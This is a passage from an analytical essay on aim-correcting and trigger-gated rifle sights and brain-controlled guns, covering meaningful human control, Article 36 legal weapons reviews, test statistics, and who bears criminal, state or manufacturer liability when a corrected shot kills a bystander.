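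The US government has made a similar argument to the UN experts. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it said the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it proposed that the experts recognise that autonomous functions can carry out those intentions more accurately and reliably.

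At the illustrative hit rates in the thousand-shot example, results match the shooter's intention 300 times with an ordinary sight and 800 times with corrected aim. If the machine instead hit someone the shooter didn't want to hit in 10 of those 800 cases, the corrected weapon would still produce 790 intended results, 490 more than the ordinary sight.

This count treats a miss and a wrongful hit as equally bad. The correction prevents 500 misses but causes 10 wrongful hits, so it is worse than no correction if one wrongful hit is worse than 50 misses. Many people would think so, although some of those 500 misses would also have hit bystanders.

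Aim correction gives the shooter more control over where the bullet goes, but trigger gating takes away some control over when it is fired. If the target is alone in a field, the timing hardly matters, and the argument for the steadier weapon is convincing. If the target is in a doorway full of people, timing can matter as much as aim. Devitt's expert archer also chooses when to release the arrow, so the argument for the steadier weapon fits a motor-moved rifle better than a gated one, as long as the motors have the right target and the shooter can override them.

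### Is the term too vague to guide design?

Critics object that people can read almost anything into "meaningful". Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the concept could become an "empty platitude", and Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) found that it still had no universally accepted one. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that parts of the concept are redundant because the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather the information that advocates ask for.

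Article 36 replies that critics who fixate on the word "meaningful" miss the point, because people would still have to agree on what the control must include if the word were "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". Ekelhof herself had noted in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) that the rival phrases have much in common once people spell them out, and that most disputes are at the margins.

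This is a reasonable answer for diplomats, but it doesn't help an engineer much. The release delay is exactly the kind of marginal case on which the accounts differ. The work of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is a better reply, because it leads to requirements that engineers can test. For a gated rifle, these might include:

- letting go of the trigger always cancels the shot
- the gate stops waiting after a fixed time, and the soldier has to pull again
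- the sight shows clearly which object it has locked
- the sight blocks the shot if it detects another person too close to the bullet's path
- the sight records the lock, the trigger pull and the release.

A design team could build these and measure how often they fail, but the concept can't determine the numbers, such as how close is "too close". A margin of half a metre would protect many bystanders, but it would also block every shot in Smart Shooter's hostage scenario. An army or police force that wanted to allow such a shot would need an override, and the person who used it would have to choose the moment to fire.

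## How do legal weapons reviews treat a weapon whose aim is shared?

If an army wants soldiers to be able to cancel a gated shot by releasing the trigger, it should require this before it buys the sight. Its lawyers can do so during the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The duty to review a weapon doesn't depend on who selects the target, so it can apply to a rifle sight that falls outside the rules on autonomous weapons.

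### Who has to review new weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), but Israel, where Smart Shooter is based, and the United States, one of the company's biggest customers, are not. Both review new weapons anyway. The US has had a formal procedure since 1974, three years before the Protocol, but it treats reviews as policy. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a legal duty.

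The ICRC argues that every state must review new weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan partly agrees, but on his reading this older duty only requires states to check a weapon against IHL before it reaches the battlefield. Article 36 applies as soon as a state starts to study a weapon, and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

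Few states seem to conduct these reviews. In The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), Buchan writes that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. The true number could be higher, since states usually keep their reviews secret. No international body oversees the reviews, and SIPRI (2015) found no established standards for carrying them out. Two armies could therefore review the same sight and reach opposite conclusions without anyone outside noticing. No state seems to have published a review of SMASH.

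The US, the UK and Australia have published parts of their procedures, which Buchan quotes. Some also appear in the ICRC's handbook for states, Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*:

| Country | Legal position | What it reviews | When it reviews again |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Not a party, reviews as policy | Weapons and weapon systems | After modifications |
| UK | Party | Weapons, even if another country's forces already use them | After any change in use or capability |
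| Australia | Party | Weapons, including "targeting devices" | For autonomous weapons, throughout their service life |

In Australia and the US, a senior military lawyer is responsible for the review and consults experts. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used review committees when Lawand wrote. Backstrom and Henderson (2012), in *New capabilities in warfare*, argue that lawyers, engineers and operators must work together, because a lawyer who doesn't know how soldiers will use a weapon can't write useful limits on it.

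A state can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. This matters for smart sights because most public performance figures come from the companies that sell them. These companies have no duty under IHL to make their products compliant. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, warn that the British Ministry of Defence could have to pay to redesign systems if lawyers find them unacceptable late in development. The section on legal and ethical questions in JSP 936, the Ministry's rules on military AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on the law.

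### The questions a reviewer asks

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, but Lawand and Buchan describe much the same sequence:

1. Is this a weapon, means or method of warfare, and is it new?
2. Does a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibit or restrict it?
3. If not, would its normal or expected use comply with the general rules of IHL and with other international law?

Lawand adds a fourth question, whether the weapon offends the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience". Both phrases come from the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties. Buchan thinks states treat the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules and that it can't make a weapon unlawful by itself.

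The second question should be quick to settle for a gated rifle. The specific bans cover things like poison, expanding bullets and blinding lasers, and a sight doesn't change the bullet. Some smart scopes contain a laser rangefinder, but the ban on blinding lasers covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

One general rule forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Lawand tells reviewers to consider the likely death rate among the people a weapon hits, and a sight that centres shots on the torso could raise it. But the rule concerns suffering that serves no military purpose, so a more accurate shot with an ordinary bullet is unlikely to break it. Another rule forbids weapons that soldiers can't direct at a specific military target, and better aim clearly helps a weapon comply with it.

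Proportionality and precautions are harder to assess in advance, because they depend on what is happening around the target. Some lawyers would leave proportionality out of weapons reviews. Lawand includes it as far as the weapon's effects are foreseeable, and Buchan wants reviewers to ask whether a weapon makes these rules harder to follow. A release delay could do that, because a soldier can't call off the attack if the rifle still fires after the soldier lets go of the trigger.

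### Is a sight a weapon?

An army could argue that it already reviewed the rifle and is now only buying an accessory. Whether this argument works depends on the country's definitions.

A 2005 Australian defence instruction lists targeting devices among weapons, so the argument that a smart sight needs no review because it isn't a weapon would fail there. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a reviewer of a missile system has to consider any targeting sensor installed as part of it. By the same logic, an army that fits a smart sight to a rifle has to consider the two together.

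The US definition leaves more room to argue that an aim-correcting sight needs no review, because it limits weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which a sight lacks. Buchan notes that the US also doesn't review means of warfare in general, so a device outside the definition could escape review. The better reading is that the sight modifies the rifle, and US rules require modified weapons to be reviewed again.

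*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) shows that defining a weapon as only the parts that do the damage ignores whether anyone can choose what to hit. Under that definition, a machine gun that a soldier fires by hand would be treated the same as one spinning uncontrollably on a vehicle that someone steers blindly by remote control, because the bullets are identical.

Buchan's test is whether a component is critical to enabling an attack. A trigger gate easily meets this test, because the rifle doesn't fire until the software allows it. So do motors that turn the barrel. A scope that displays an aim point is a less clear case, since the shooter can ignore it. Even if the scope isn't part of the weapon, it can be a *means of warfare*, which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. He includes software that suggests targets, even when people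 make the final decision.

A smart sight also suggests targets by drawing boxes around them. An Article 36 review therefore covers the boxes, the gate and the motors together, even if separate rules on autonomous weapons and decision support would each leave some of them out.

### When does an update make the sight new?

Lawand says that states should review a weapon again if they modify it after an earlier review. Read literally, this would include trivial changes, such as a new font in the display. Buchan limits the requirement to material changes. He counts letting network-defense software pursue attackers onto their own networks as material, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel.

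Others want reviewers to keep monitoring the weapon throughout its life. Australia plans to do this for autonomous weapons. Buchan says Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, who wrote a 2023 article on reviewing such weapons, support this approach. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that one review before deployment isn't enough for systems that learn, because their behaviour can change after soldiers start using them.

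It is important to ask the maker of a smart sight whether it keeps learning in the field. If the software stays fixed between updates, Buchan's test is workable, but someone has to judge whether each update is material. The amount of code changed is a poor guide, because changing a single number can produce a sight that sometimes picks targets. Suppose a sight loses its target behind a tree and searches for 0.2 seconds before dropping the lock. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second could move 30 centimetres in either direction in that time, so the software has to search a strip 60 centimetres wide. If an update changes the limit to 2 seconds, the strip becomes 6 metres wide. It could easily contain several people, and the sight might lock onto the wrong one.

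Here is how the test might apply to some other updates:

| Update | New review? |
|---|---|
| Brighter display | No |
| Longer battery life, with no change to tracking | No |
| Recognition of a new model of drone | Usually only a test, unless false detections rise |
| A wider gate, so that the rifle fires sooner | Yes, because more shots will miss |
| Boxes around people as well as drones | Yes |
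| Target suggestions from a radar network | Yes |
| Automatic choice of a replacement target | Yes, and the sight may now count as autonomous |

The British rule is simpler to apply because any change in use or capability leads to another review, but it would also create more work. An army that receives monthly updates might sensibly let engineers approve the minor ones using criteria that lawyers wrote in advance.

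### The device or the device with a soldier?

Reviewers can measure an ordinary rifle's accuracy on a bench and treat the soldier's skill as a matter for training, but they cannot separate the weapon from the soldier in this way when the two share control of the aim.

Suppose a sight puts its box around the wrong object 2% of the time. If soldiers notice nine out of ten of these mistakes, they lock onto the wrong object 0.2% of the time. If tired soldiers under fire notice only half, they do so 1% of the time, five times as often. A laboratory test of the sight would show a 2% error rate in both cases. Reviewers have good reason to worry about this, because in the experiments on reliance, people used the same aid well or badly depending on what they knew about its reliability and how much they could see for themselves.

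There are two legal grounds for including the soldier in a weapons review. The first is that the soldier is part of the weapon system. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, defines a weapon system as including the personnel needed to operate it, and Koecke relies on this definition for brain-controlled weapons. The second ground seems simpler. Lawand says that a reviewer can't assess a weapon in isolation from the way soldiers will use it, including their tactics and operating procedures. The expected users of a smart sight are soldiers with a certain amount of training, so the reviewer can require tests with such soldiers without treating them as part of the weapon system.

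If a reviewer approves a weapon on the assumption that operators get 40 hours of training, and an army later cuts that to four, the army is no longer using the weapon as the reviewer expected, even though its hardware and software have not changed. The reviewer should treat the cut as a material change.

Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a sight can perform well in tests for reasons nobody understands. Buchan warns that its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Sari and Evans add that AI systems are prone to errors outside the conditions their designers intended. A sight trained to find drones against European skies might do worse over desert, and the soldier using it may have no way to tell. When experts can't explain or predict a system well enough, Buchan suggests remedies such as limiting it to stable surroundings or defensive use, or keeping it under direct human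 control. If these don't work, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

### A worked review

In a hypothetical case, a state party's army wants to buy a gated rifle sight much like SMASH, with one mode for drones and another for people. The figures below are illustrative.

**Intended use.** The army says it wants the sight to protect bases from small drones. The reviewer should ask who will carry it and where. If soldiers will also take it on patrol, they will probably use both modes, regardless of the stated purpose.

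**Test data.** Lawand lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, among the things to check. For this sight, hit rates aren't enough:

| What to find out | How to test it |
|---|---|
| How often the lock moves to another object | Recorded video, then live trials in which targets cross |
| Whether letting go of the trigger always stops the shot | Releases at every stage of the delay |
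| How long soldiers wait for a shot | Rested and tired soldiers, with moving targets |
| Whether soldiers notice a wrong box | Simulated patrols with deliberate mistakes |
| What the sight does when it fails | Rain, dusk, glare, cold, low battery and jamming |
| Whether an outsider can alter the software | Attempts to break in, as researchers did with TrackingPoint |

The number of trials depends on how low the reviewer needs the error rate to be. If n independent trials produce no wrong locks, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p when

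(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 5%, that takes 59 trials. For a limit of 0.5%, it takes 598.

Trials with the same soldier aren't fully independent, because a careless soldier will make similar mistakes each time. Statisticians correct for this with

effective trials = trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials per soldier and ρ is how alike one soldier's results are, from 0 to 1. If 20 soldiers do 30 trials each and ρ is 0.1, the 600 trials are worth only about 154. It would be much better to have 200 soldiers do three trials each, which are worth 500. Engineers can run the software on thousands of recorded scenes, but only tests with many soldiers can show how people respond to it.

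**Limits on use.** Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, and Lawand wants armies to write these into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells fighters from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground. Its reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. For the sight, the conditions might be these:

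- Soldiers use gated fire only in the light and weather the testers covered.
- The gate times out after five seconds.
- Soldiers consider where bullets that miss a drone will come down.
- The sight drops its lock when it loses the target.

In training, soldiers learn how often the sight is wrong and practise with deliberate errors, including boxes around the wrong object. They also practise letting go of the trigger during the delay. Everyone must pass a test like the one in the review before using the sight on operations.

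**Logging.** The sight records locks, trigger pulls, shots, video and its software version, and the army compares these records with the test results. If the reviewer accepted a wrong-lock rate of 5% and 11 of the first 100 locks in the field are wrong, the army should stop using the gate until it knows why. With a true rate of 5% or less, the chance of a result that bad is at most about 1%.

The reviewer should review the weapon again after a material update or bad field results, and also if the army fits the sight to a heavier gun, puts it on a remote mount, changes the ammunition or gives it to soldiers with less training. A new treaty can also require a new review. The UK already considers likely changes in the law, so a British reviewer might ask how the instrument that UN experts are due to draft in 2027 and 2028 would classify automatic locks.

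### Approved for drones, used against people

The same sight could pass this review for use against drones and fail it for use against people. If it locks onto the wrong target in 2% of cases, the usual result when firing at drones is a wasted bullet or a dead bird, but when firing at people the wrong target is a bystander, and the usual result could be a dead civilian. A reviewer might reasonably accept an error rate of up to 5% for drones and insist on a limit of 0.5% for people.

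In the Dutch army's trial of SMASH, soldiers hit all 67 drones. The published accounts don't say whether there were any wrong locks. If there were none, and the trials were independent, 67 would be enough to support the 5% limit but far too few for the 0.5% limit. Drones are also a poor substitute for people in such a test, because a drone in the sky has little around it for the lock to move to, whereas a man in a street may be standing beside three others in similar clothes. He may also surrender, and a test with drones doesn't show whether a soldier could stop a shot when someone raises his hands.

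Approvals that depend on the target are not new. Buchan thinks a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon only against structures or empty vehicles, because the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people. The sight's approval could also depend on the target because of the ammunition it is used with. According to the ICRC, customary law forbids using bullets that explode inside the body against people, so soldiers couldn't fire them at people even if an army could lawfully issue them for use against drones.

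When soldiers carry a drone sight on their only rifle and the sight has a mode for people, firing at people is part of its expected use, even if the army bought it for drones. If the sight stays on a base's air-defence post, the army can fairly argue that shooting people with it is misuse, and that a reviewer doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse.

Assaad and Dorsey call this kind of drift "intention creep". Their example is Project Maven, an American video-analysis system that operators later adapted for choosing targets. A double click could change what a smart sight does, and they point out that a system may fall outside its original approval when its function changes.

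The surest condition is therefore that the army order sights without the mode for people. Marco Sassòli, an IHL scholar whom Buchan quotes, notes that a review can lead to "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". Soldiers who met an enemy on foot would lose the aim correction but could still defend themselves with an ordinary red-dot sight. If the army wanted aim correction against people as well, it could ask for a second review with the right tests.

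### Guns that read the brain

Koecke reviews two weapons that don't exist yet. Both use a brain–computer interface (BCI) to control a machine gun on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The soldier has a neural implant and watches the vehicle's surroundings from a distance.

In *Mode A*, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. A computer recognises the pattern of brain activity and fires the gun. This is an *active* BCI, because the soldier produces the signal on purpose.

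*Mode B* uses a *reactive* BCI, which detects the brain's response to something the person sees. The system shows the soldier a new picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds. When the soldier's brain responds to a lawful target, the gun fires. According to Koecke, this happens before the soldier is aware of having seen the target. The soldier can leave the system at any time, but can't stop a particular shot.

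Koecke first argues that the soldier has not become a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument, and a soldier with a gun fused to one hand would still be a person using a gun. But Koecke regards the soldier as part of a *weapon system*, and therefore as a means of warfare. An enemy who captures the BCI vehicle, unlike one who captures a rifle, can't fire it without its operator's brain. The soldier remains a combatant with all the usual rights and duties. The legal scholars Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja had reached a similar view of soldiers with BCIs in 2018.

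The captured-rifle argument is too broad. A rifle with a fingerprint lock also fires only for its owner, but nobody would call the owner part of the rifle. Schmitt's definition also covers a tank's crew, since they are personnel needed to operate it, so it doesn't single out BCIs either. In Mode A, the soldier's brain does roughly what a trigger finger does. Mode B supports the argument better, because the soldier's brain also does the recognising, which would otherwise need a computer or a conscious decision.

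This makes little difference to the review, because a reviewer has to assess the vehicle and the implant in their expected use, including the soldier's part. The army would probably have to test each operator, because brain signals differ from person to person and a decoder that works for one soldier may fail for another.

### Why Koecke rejects Mode B

Mode A passes Koecke's review because the soldier can hesitate, look again and decide, as with any remote-controlled gun. Mode B fails, in four steps:

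1. A soldier has to be able to ensure that attacks respect distinction and proportionality. Meaningful human control isn't a separate requirement of Article 36, but it is a useful shorthand for this ability.
2. Good test results aren't enough. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues after testing, and an obvious precaution is available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously.
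3. Speed doesn't justify giving up that precaution. A ban would bind both sides, and an army can't use the pace of a battle as an excuse if its own weapons set that pace.
4. The soldier therefore needs to be able to veto each attack. Mode B leaves no time for a veto, so it is unlawful from the start.

Koecke considers the alternative to step 2. An army could run simulations, record what the soldier's brain responded to, and then ask the soldier to judge the same scenes consciously. If the two nearly always agreed, the army could argue that the system was predictable enough. Several writers on autonomous weapons also hold that control during design and testing can be sufficient.

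On current evidence, Mode B might fail that easier test too. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army Research Laboratory study in which people had to respond to images of armed people and ignore images of unarmed people. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. At four images a second, a 5% error rate would mean 12 errors a minute. Some would be missed enemies, but a few shots at unarmed people would be enough for a reviewer to reject the weapon. This objection is simpler than Koecke's, though better technology could remove it.

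### Does the signal outpace awareness?

Koecke says that the brain responds to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees it, before they are consciously aware of it. The timing is well established, but the claim about awareness is doubtful, and its sources are mostly works by lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

These systems usually detect a brain wave called the P300, which typically peaks 300 milliseconds or more after someone sees what they were looking for. Many neuroscientists associate it with conscious recognition, and it tends to be weak or absent when people fail to notice a target. Others think awareness begins earlier, at around 200 milliseconds. On either view, a soldier in Mode B would often be aware of the target by the time the computer detected the signal.

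Koecke's conclusion can still hold, because a soldier can be aware of a target without having time to act. Suppose the soldier becomes aware of a man at 300 milliseconds and the gun fires at 350. If stopping the gun takes another 250 milliseconds, the soldier couldn't stop it until 550 milliseconds, which is 200 milliseconds too late. The real problem with Mode B is that the soldier never decides to fire and has no time to object, and arguing this doesn't require a theory of when consciousness begins.

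One remedy would be for the system to display the target and wait a second before firing, so that the soldier would have time to veto the shot. But Mode B would then be slower than an ordinary trigger pull and lose its main advantage.

That advantage is also questionable. Ordinary image-recognition software can find a person in a picture in a few tens of milliseconds, although Koecke describes the brain's response as much faster than any computer. A computer is much less able than a soldier to tell whether that person is a fighter or a farmer shooting at a wolf, but there is little reason to think a soldier can tell in the first third of a second either.

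### Does a lawful weapon need a veto?

The legal scholar Gregor Noll goes further than Koecke, arguing that applying proportionality requires an inner dialogue in language, so someone who reacts without conscious thought can't apply IHL at all. Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason in words either, and that the law leaves them a fairly broad margin of judgement. The reply seems right, but it makes Koecke's own position harder to defend. If IHL accepts a soldier's split-second reaction with a rifle, why would it reject the same reaction through an implant? The best answer is probably that a soldier with a rifle can keep a finger off the trigger until a threat is likely, whereas in Mode B any glance could fire a shot.

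Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers, including William Boothby and Schmitt, would keep proportionality out of weapons reviews and leave it to commanders planning particular attacks. Koecke admits that someone could make the same argument about precautions. On that view, an army could lawfully acquire Mode B, although its commanders might rarely be allowed to switch it on.

Koecke's argument about speed also has a gap. A ban on Mode B would slow both sides to the speed of conscious decisions or of computers, and computers can be very fast. An army without Mode B could still be at a disadvantage against an enemy with a lawful autonomous gun.

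The finding that Mode B is unlawful from the start is probably too broad. Under Article 36, a reviewer considers whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", and Koecke's examples all concern people: irregular fighters, civilians who join in the fighting and the man with the wolf. If the gun could fire only at small drones over empty sea, a mistaken shot would rarely hurt anyone, and a fraction of a second might matter a great deal. A reviewer could forbid Mode B against people and still allow that use, as with the rifle sight.

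Mode A, on the other hand, passes too easily. Koecke's approval depends on the soldier's decision being conscious, but the computer still has to read that decision correctly. If the decoder checked the soldier's brain once a second and mistook ordinary thought for a button press in one check out of 1,000, the weapon would fire without a command an average of 3.6 times an hour. A reviewer should ask for each operator's false-firing rate, measured over many hours and under stress, and for a separate safety catch that the soldier works by hand.

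Koecke notes that researchers are moving towards hybrid systems that use both kinds of signal. In a weapon, the soldier's quick reaction could trigger a box around a possible target, and the soldier could then fire by imagining the button press. This would restore the soldier's veto and keep some of the speed. But the soldier would have to judge a box that came from their own first impression, and might find it even harder to doubt than one from a machine.

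## Who is responsible when a corrected shot hits the wrong person?

Quite possibly nobody is guilty of a war crime. International criminal law mainly punishes people who mean to attack civilians, and a soldier whose sight locked onto the wrong person usually meant to shoot someone else. Depending on why the shot went wrong, the soldier's state may still owe the victim's family compensation, and the family may be able to sue the manufacturer.

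### One death, four versions

Suppose a soldier on patrol has a gated rifle sight with a mode for people. The soldier locks onto a man 100 metres away in a market street and squeezes the trigger, and a shopkeeper dies. This could have happened in at least four ways:

1. *Wrong choice.* The man was the shopkeeper, carrying a length of pipe that the soldier took for a rifle. The sight worked perfectly.
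2. *Jumping lock.* The soldier locked onto a gunman. The shopkeeper crossed in front of him, the lock jumped to the shopkeeper, and the soldier kept the crosshairs lined up until the rifle fired.
3. *Release delay.* The lock stayed on the gunman, but the rifle took four seconds to fire. In that time the shopkeeper walked into the line of fire.
4. *Update.* The gunman stepped behind a van. The sight used to drop the lock when this happened, but since last month's update it has searched for two seconds. It found the shopkeeper coming round the van.

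Different people could have prevented each death:

| | Wrong choice | Jumping lock | Release delay | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter | Look for longer | Let go, if there was time to notice | Let go of the trigger | Very little, without training on the new version |
| Commander | Set stricter rules for opening fire | Forbid gated fire in crowds | Forbid gated fire in crowds | Hold the update back until soldiers have trained with it |
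| Maker | Very little | Make the sight drop doubtful locks | Add a time limit or a check for bystanders | Test the update with people crossing |
| Reviewer | Test whether boxes affect soldiers' choices | Set a maximum rate of wrong locks | Require that letting go cancels the shot | Review the changed sight |
| State | Train soldiers better | Buy the sight without the mode for people | Make a time limit a condition of purchase | Oblige the maker to disclose such changes |

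They also knew different things. Only the soldier saw the pipe. The maker probably knew the most about jumping locks, because it should have test data that the soldier may never have seen. Everyone knew about the release delay, but only the soldier could see the street.

In the fourth version, the soldier didn't know that the search had been lengthened, and the engineer who lengthened it knew nothing about the street. According to StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2021), the Israeli army asked Smart Shooter to rework SMASH to track fire kites and balloons, so the army at least knew about that change.

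### When is a wrong shot a war crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that, under the ICC's reading, recklessness is not enough, so a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk does not meet this requirement. The court followed that reading in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

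A mistake of fact can therefore be a complete defence. If the soldier honestly believed the shopkeeper was an enemy fighter, the soldier did not intend to attack a civilian. The Statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges may not believe that a soldier made an absurd one. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank".

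Under the Rome Statute, the soldier in the first version is guilty only if they knew the man was a civilian. In the others, the soldier meant to shoot a gunman and is guilty only if they realised in time that the shot would hit the shopkeeper and let it happen anyway. Bo also cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether an unlawful attack that results from a system's failure counts as the user's act. There is less reason for that doubt with a rifle than with an autonomous weapon, because the soldier was pointing the barrel and squeezing the trigger.

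Additional Protocol I uses a different word, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. On their reading, a soldier who thought the man might well be a shopkeeper and fired anyway could be guilty.

Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of attacking, while the Protocol's crime requires death or serious injury. An aim-correcting sight makes no difference to whether a soldier has committed the Rome Statute crime, but it could turn a miss into a grave breach of the Protocol, even though the soldier made the same decision.

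Requiring more than recklessness for liability gives soldiers and commanders a reason not to ask how often their sight is wrong. But if recklessness is enough, the law might punish soldiers who took a lawful risk and were unlucky, since almost every shot near civilians carries some foreseeable danger. A sensible standard would have to consider how large the risk was and whether the soldier had a good reason to take it.

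A lower standard might not make many people liable anyway. Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), deals with attacks in which people use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to help choose targets. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the article finds that even recklessness could be hard to prove in most cases where people and machines work together, partly because the machine changes what the person perceives. A soldier who trusts the lock completely doesn't foresee that it will jump, so they can't have accepted that risk.

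Besides war crimes, national courts and courts martial can try soldiers for manslaughter or neglect of duty, which often require only negligence. One of these may be the most realistic charge against a soldier who saw the shopkeeper coming and didn't let go.

### Commanders, engineers and reviewers

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander should have known about them and failed to act. This is a much lower standard than the one for the shooter, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot can't form criminal intent, so there may be no underlying crime when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian. A shared shot involves a soldier who could have committed a crime, but if the soldier made an honest mistake, neither the soldier nor the commander is guilty.

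A commander may know in advance that some mistakes are nearly certain. If a jumping lock causes 1% of shots to hit the wrong person, and a unit fires 500 shots, then

chance of at least one wrongful hit = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

This probably doesn't amount to intentionally attacking civilians, because the commander still directs every attack at fighters. An army that fires thousands of ordinary bullets in towns also knows that some will hit bystanders. The figure is more relevant to the duty to take precautions. A commander who knew it and had a safer sight available would find it hard to justify choosing this one.

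The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces an article by Bo on whether someone commits a war crime by letting a machine continue an unlawful attack. According to Opinio Juris, the idea of committing a crime by omission seems to apply only to crimes defined by their result. That fits the Protocol better than the Rome Statute.

The design of the trigger could therefore affect who is guilty. If one pull commits the rifle to fire, a soldier who sees the shopkeeper and doesn't press a cancel button has failed to act. If the soldier has to keep squeezing until the rifle fires, continuing to squeeze after seeing the shopkeeper looks much more like an act. The second design would give prosecutors a simpler case and soldiers a simpler rule to remember.

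Engineers and reviewers are even harder to prosecute. Bo asks when programmers, or the officials who carry out Article 36 reviews, might be criminally responsible, and quotes Gaeta's suggestion that a serious failure to determine whether a weapon is illegal could be enough. But a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent, because the engineer who lengthened the search wanted the sight to stay locked on gunmen. The prosecutor would also have to show that the shopkeeper's death was a foreseeable result of a change made a month earlier and far away. If an engineer had ignored test videos in which the lock jumped to passers-by, foreseeability wouldn't be difficult to prove, but intent still would be.

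### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its soldiers do, and the family doesn't have to prove that anyone committed a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the Protocol must pay compensation if the case demands it. The Protocol's rules include a duty to take feasible precautions. In the third version, the family's lawyers could argue that this duty required an army that fires into market streets to buy a sight with a time limit. In the fourth, a state party to the Protocol that skipped the review of a major update may also have broken Article 36.

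If everyone took every feasible precaution and the shopkeeper died anyway, there may be no violation. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for an honest and reasonable mistake. Even if there was a violation, the family may have no court to go to. US law, for example, keeps the government immune from claims arising from combat in wartime.

States sometimes pay without accepting that they broke the law. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US "immediately announced its intention to compensate" the victims' families, according to its filing at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

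### Suing the maker

Some of the Flight 655 families also sued the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. Judge Tashima's opinion in *Nejad v. United States* describes one case, in which relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors. A 1992 opinion by Judge Reinhardt of the Ninth Circuit appeals court describes another, in which relatives claimed that Aegis had design defects. That court rejected their claims against both the government and the makers. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military directs force at, and that letting families sue the makers would create such a duty indirectly.

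A family suing today would probably have a better chance. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and an injured American soldier, Winston Hencely, sued the company for failing to supervise the man. The U.S. Supreme Court let the claim go ahead by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The majority held that a contractor escapes state law if it was carrying out the military's own decision, but not merely because the harm happened in a war zone.

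The ruling restates a test from an older case, *Boyle*, about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. The maker of military equipment has a defence against a claim of bad design if

- the government approved precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the maker warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

The maker generally has no such defence if it sold a stock model, or if the specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm. If an army asked for a sight that keeps searching for two seconds after losing its target, and the maker warned that it might lock onto a passer-by, the defence should protect the maker. If the army bought a standard sight and never specified what it should do after losing a target, the defence probably fails, because the maker's engineers chose the two-second search themselves.

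That only gets the family into court. *Hencely* concerned an American soldier and a company's failure to supervise a worker, so judges could still treat a foreign bystander and a shot in combat differently. The three dissenters thought that even Hencely's claim intruded on the government's war powers. The family would also have to prove that a defect in the sight caused the death, which may be impossible without the sight's data.

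### Is there a responsibility gap?

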